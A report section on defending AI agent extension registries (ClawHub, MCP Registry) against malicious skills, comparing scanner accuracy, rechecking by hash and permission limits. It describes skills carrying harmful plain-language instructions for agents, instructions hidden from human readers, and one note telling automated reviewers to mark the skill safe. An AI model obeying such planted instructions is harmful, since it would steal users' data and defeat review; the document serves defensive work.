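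Malware that lies dormant makes *E* longer. The browser extension described earlier waited three days before running its hidden code. Other malware checks whether it is running on a researcher's machine. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found such checks among the hardest tricks to detect, and the tools caught an average of 51.7% of the packages that used them. A skill that links to an outside page can pass any delay if the page changes only afterward, as happened with AIR's test skill.

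Delays also hold back legitimate security fixes. A user who waits a week before installing each update stays exposed for a week after the fix becomes public, while attackers can study it. Someone has to decide which updates are urgent enough to skip the wait, and a hijacker has an incentive to label a malicious version as an urgent fix.

### How accurate the scanners are

During a delay, scanners do much of the checking. ClawHub shows the results of three: one in which a language model reads the skill, one that searches the files for known dangerous patterns without running them (static analysis), and VirusTotal, which passes files to many antivirus programs. Xiong and Zhang found 61,990 listings with a clear result from all three. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these, or 38%. At least one flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags meant "suspicious". The language model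 labelled 22,862 listings suspicious and one malicious.

To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers with five and seven years' experience read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look into, which is a broader test than whether the skill is malicious. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
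|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

Requiring only one flag would not solve the problem, since the reviewers also flagged 24.16% of the skills that all three scanners had passed.

These rates apply to 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to their archive, and this pool probably doesn't resemble the whole registry. VirusTotal flagged about 8% of the 61,990 listings but wrongly flagged 15.5% of the harmless skills in the pool. The precision figures are also likely too high for ClawHub as a whole. The rates in the table imply that about 39% of the pool deserved a flag. If only 5% of all skills deserved one, the language model's precision would be about 15%.

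A larger test shows how much the result depends on the sample. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The researchers found 703 of the malicious skills in public registries and on sharing sites, and made most of the rest by inserting known attacks into harmless skills. They kept a generated skill only if its attack worked when an agent used it in a sealed environment.

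The best detector reached an F1 of 88.6%. The strongest tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks written as code, but its recall fell sharply on attacks written as instructions to the agent. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the full test but at the top when tested only on skills from public sources, a difference of up to 66 percentage points in recall. Those public skills are unusually similar. Two accounts published 81% of them, and most were part of a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency. A registry that tuned its scanners on past attacks could therefore score very well and still miss the next campaign.

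Scanners do better on ordinary packages. In the comparison of npm detectors, the best of 11 tools reached an F1 of 95.98% on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. But 80.3% of that malware was not disguised, which the researchers attribute to npm's lack of compulsory scanning before publication. ClawHub does scan before publication, so attackers there have more reason to disguise their malware.

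Harmful instructions are hard to scan for because ordinary skills also tell agents to install programs and read files. According to VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), 62% of the 6,637 malicious skills in its collection contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language. Anyone who read those files could usually see the instructions, though the skill's author might have made them look routine.

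In 90 of the skills (1.4%), the author hid the instruction from human readers, for instance in text that a web page doesn't display but an agent still reads. Some of these were demonstrations with harmless payloads. One skill contained a note telling automated reviewers that it had passed an audit and that they should mark it safe. VirusTotal recommends reading the raw file instead of the web page and removing invisible characters before scanning. Both steps take little work, and a registry could do them for everyone.

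Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic began scanning the add-ons in its business marketplace for malicious code, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. Microsoft scans every extension in its VS Code marketplace, whoever installs it.

### Checking again after a change

A sleeper passes a scan because its files are harmless when the scanner reads them, so a registry also has to detect later changes. The simplest method is to store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, with each scan result. Any edit to the file changes its hash, so the registry can treat the result as expired when the file's current hash no longer matches the stored one.

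Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how much work checking each release would create for the official MCP Registry. Over 89 days in spring and summer 2026, the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. By the end, servers' descriptions were changing about 39 times a day. Rechecking only the changed descriptions would take about 39 scans a day, while rechecking the whole registry every week would take about 2,700 a day.

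Old results make a scanner less accurate. In Bharti's scanner, 747 of 18,543 results (4.03%) referred to a description that the registry no longer published. About half of these were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. The rest became outdated when publishers edited their text.

A registry that rechecked only the publishers who change things most often would probably miss most later changes. Bharti ranked servers by past changes and rechecked the top 5%, which caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed later. The share fell to about 10% when new servers were included, because they made up roughly half of those that changed and had no history to rank. Bharti therefore recommends rechecking whenever the hash changes, and also rechecking everything regularly.

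The MCP Registry limits descriptions to 100 characters, and a server can change what its tools do without changing its description. Bharti didn't observe the tools themselves. To protect users, a hash would have to cover everything the agent reads or runs, including the tool list, the scripts and any outside page the instructions rely on. A skill's author could store an outside page's hash in the skill, and the agent would refuse the page if it changed. Every edit to the page would then require a new version of the skill, which would go through the registry's checks.

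Other changes could trigger a review too. The table lists those that would have applied in the cases described earlier.

| Change | Earlier case | Has anyone tested the check? |
|---|---|---|
| A new account publishes the package | event-stream | For false alarms, but not for sales |
| The text or files change | Paperclip skills | For workload, on MCP descriptions only |
| The extension gains a permission, a download address or a dependency | Paperclip skills, GlassWorm | No test found |
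| An outside page that it relies on changes | AIR's skill | No test found |

Santos-Grueiro's data suggest that reviewing every new publishing account would be manageable. Across about 63,000 releases of 815 packages in five registries, a check for publishers or signing keys new to the package raised 274 alerts after predictable changes were excluded, or about one for every 230 releases. But the check missed all 21 malicious npm releases whose publishing account Santos-Grueiro could identify or infer, because a hijacker publishes from the usual account. Someone who bought the account itself would get past the check in the same way.

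Reviewers also have to consider what a change makes possible. A reviewer who looked only for malware would have approved event-stream's new dependency, which was harmless at first. A more careful reviewer might have asked why such a popular library needed a new package from an unknown publisher, and pinned the package's version and hash so that a later release could not replace it unnoticed.

ClawHub scans every new version, but OpenClaw's guide doesn't mention a new security review when a plugin or skill changes owner.

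### Limiting what an extension can do

Limiting what a skill can do reduces the damage from an attack that every check has missed. If the agent's software allowed a skill to do only what its author had declared, a spreadsheet skill with no declared network access could not upload SSH keys, however old or trusted its publisher's account. The limits also cover dormant code and pages that change later, because they apply whenever the attack starts.

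According to Novaknown, a company can already set Claude Code to stop skills from running shell commands and restrict which plugin marketplaces its staff may use. The Paperclip skills contained instructions to download and run a program, so blocking shell commands would probably have stopped that attack, but it would also break many legitimate skills. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could read, 58.08% mentioned running commands and 57.06% mentioned network access. VirusTotal also advises requiring the user's approval before a skill can change an agent's memory and configuration files, because instructions saved there can outlast the skill.

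None of these sources measures how many attacks such limits would stop. These limits would work best where the harmful action is unrelated to the extension's job. The postmark-mcp package needed to send email, and its attack was to send one extra copy. A limit on network access would have allowed that. Only a narrower rule, such as showing the user every recipient before sending, would have exposed it.
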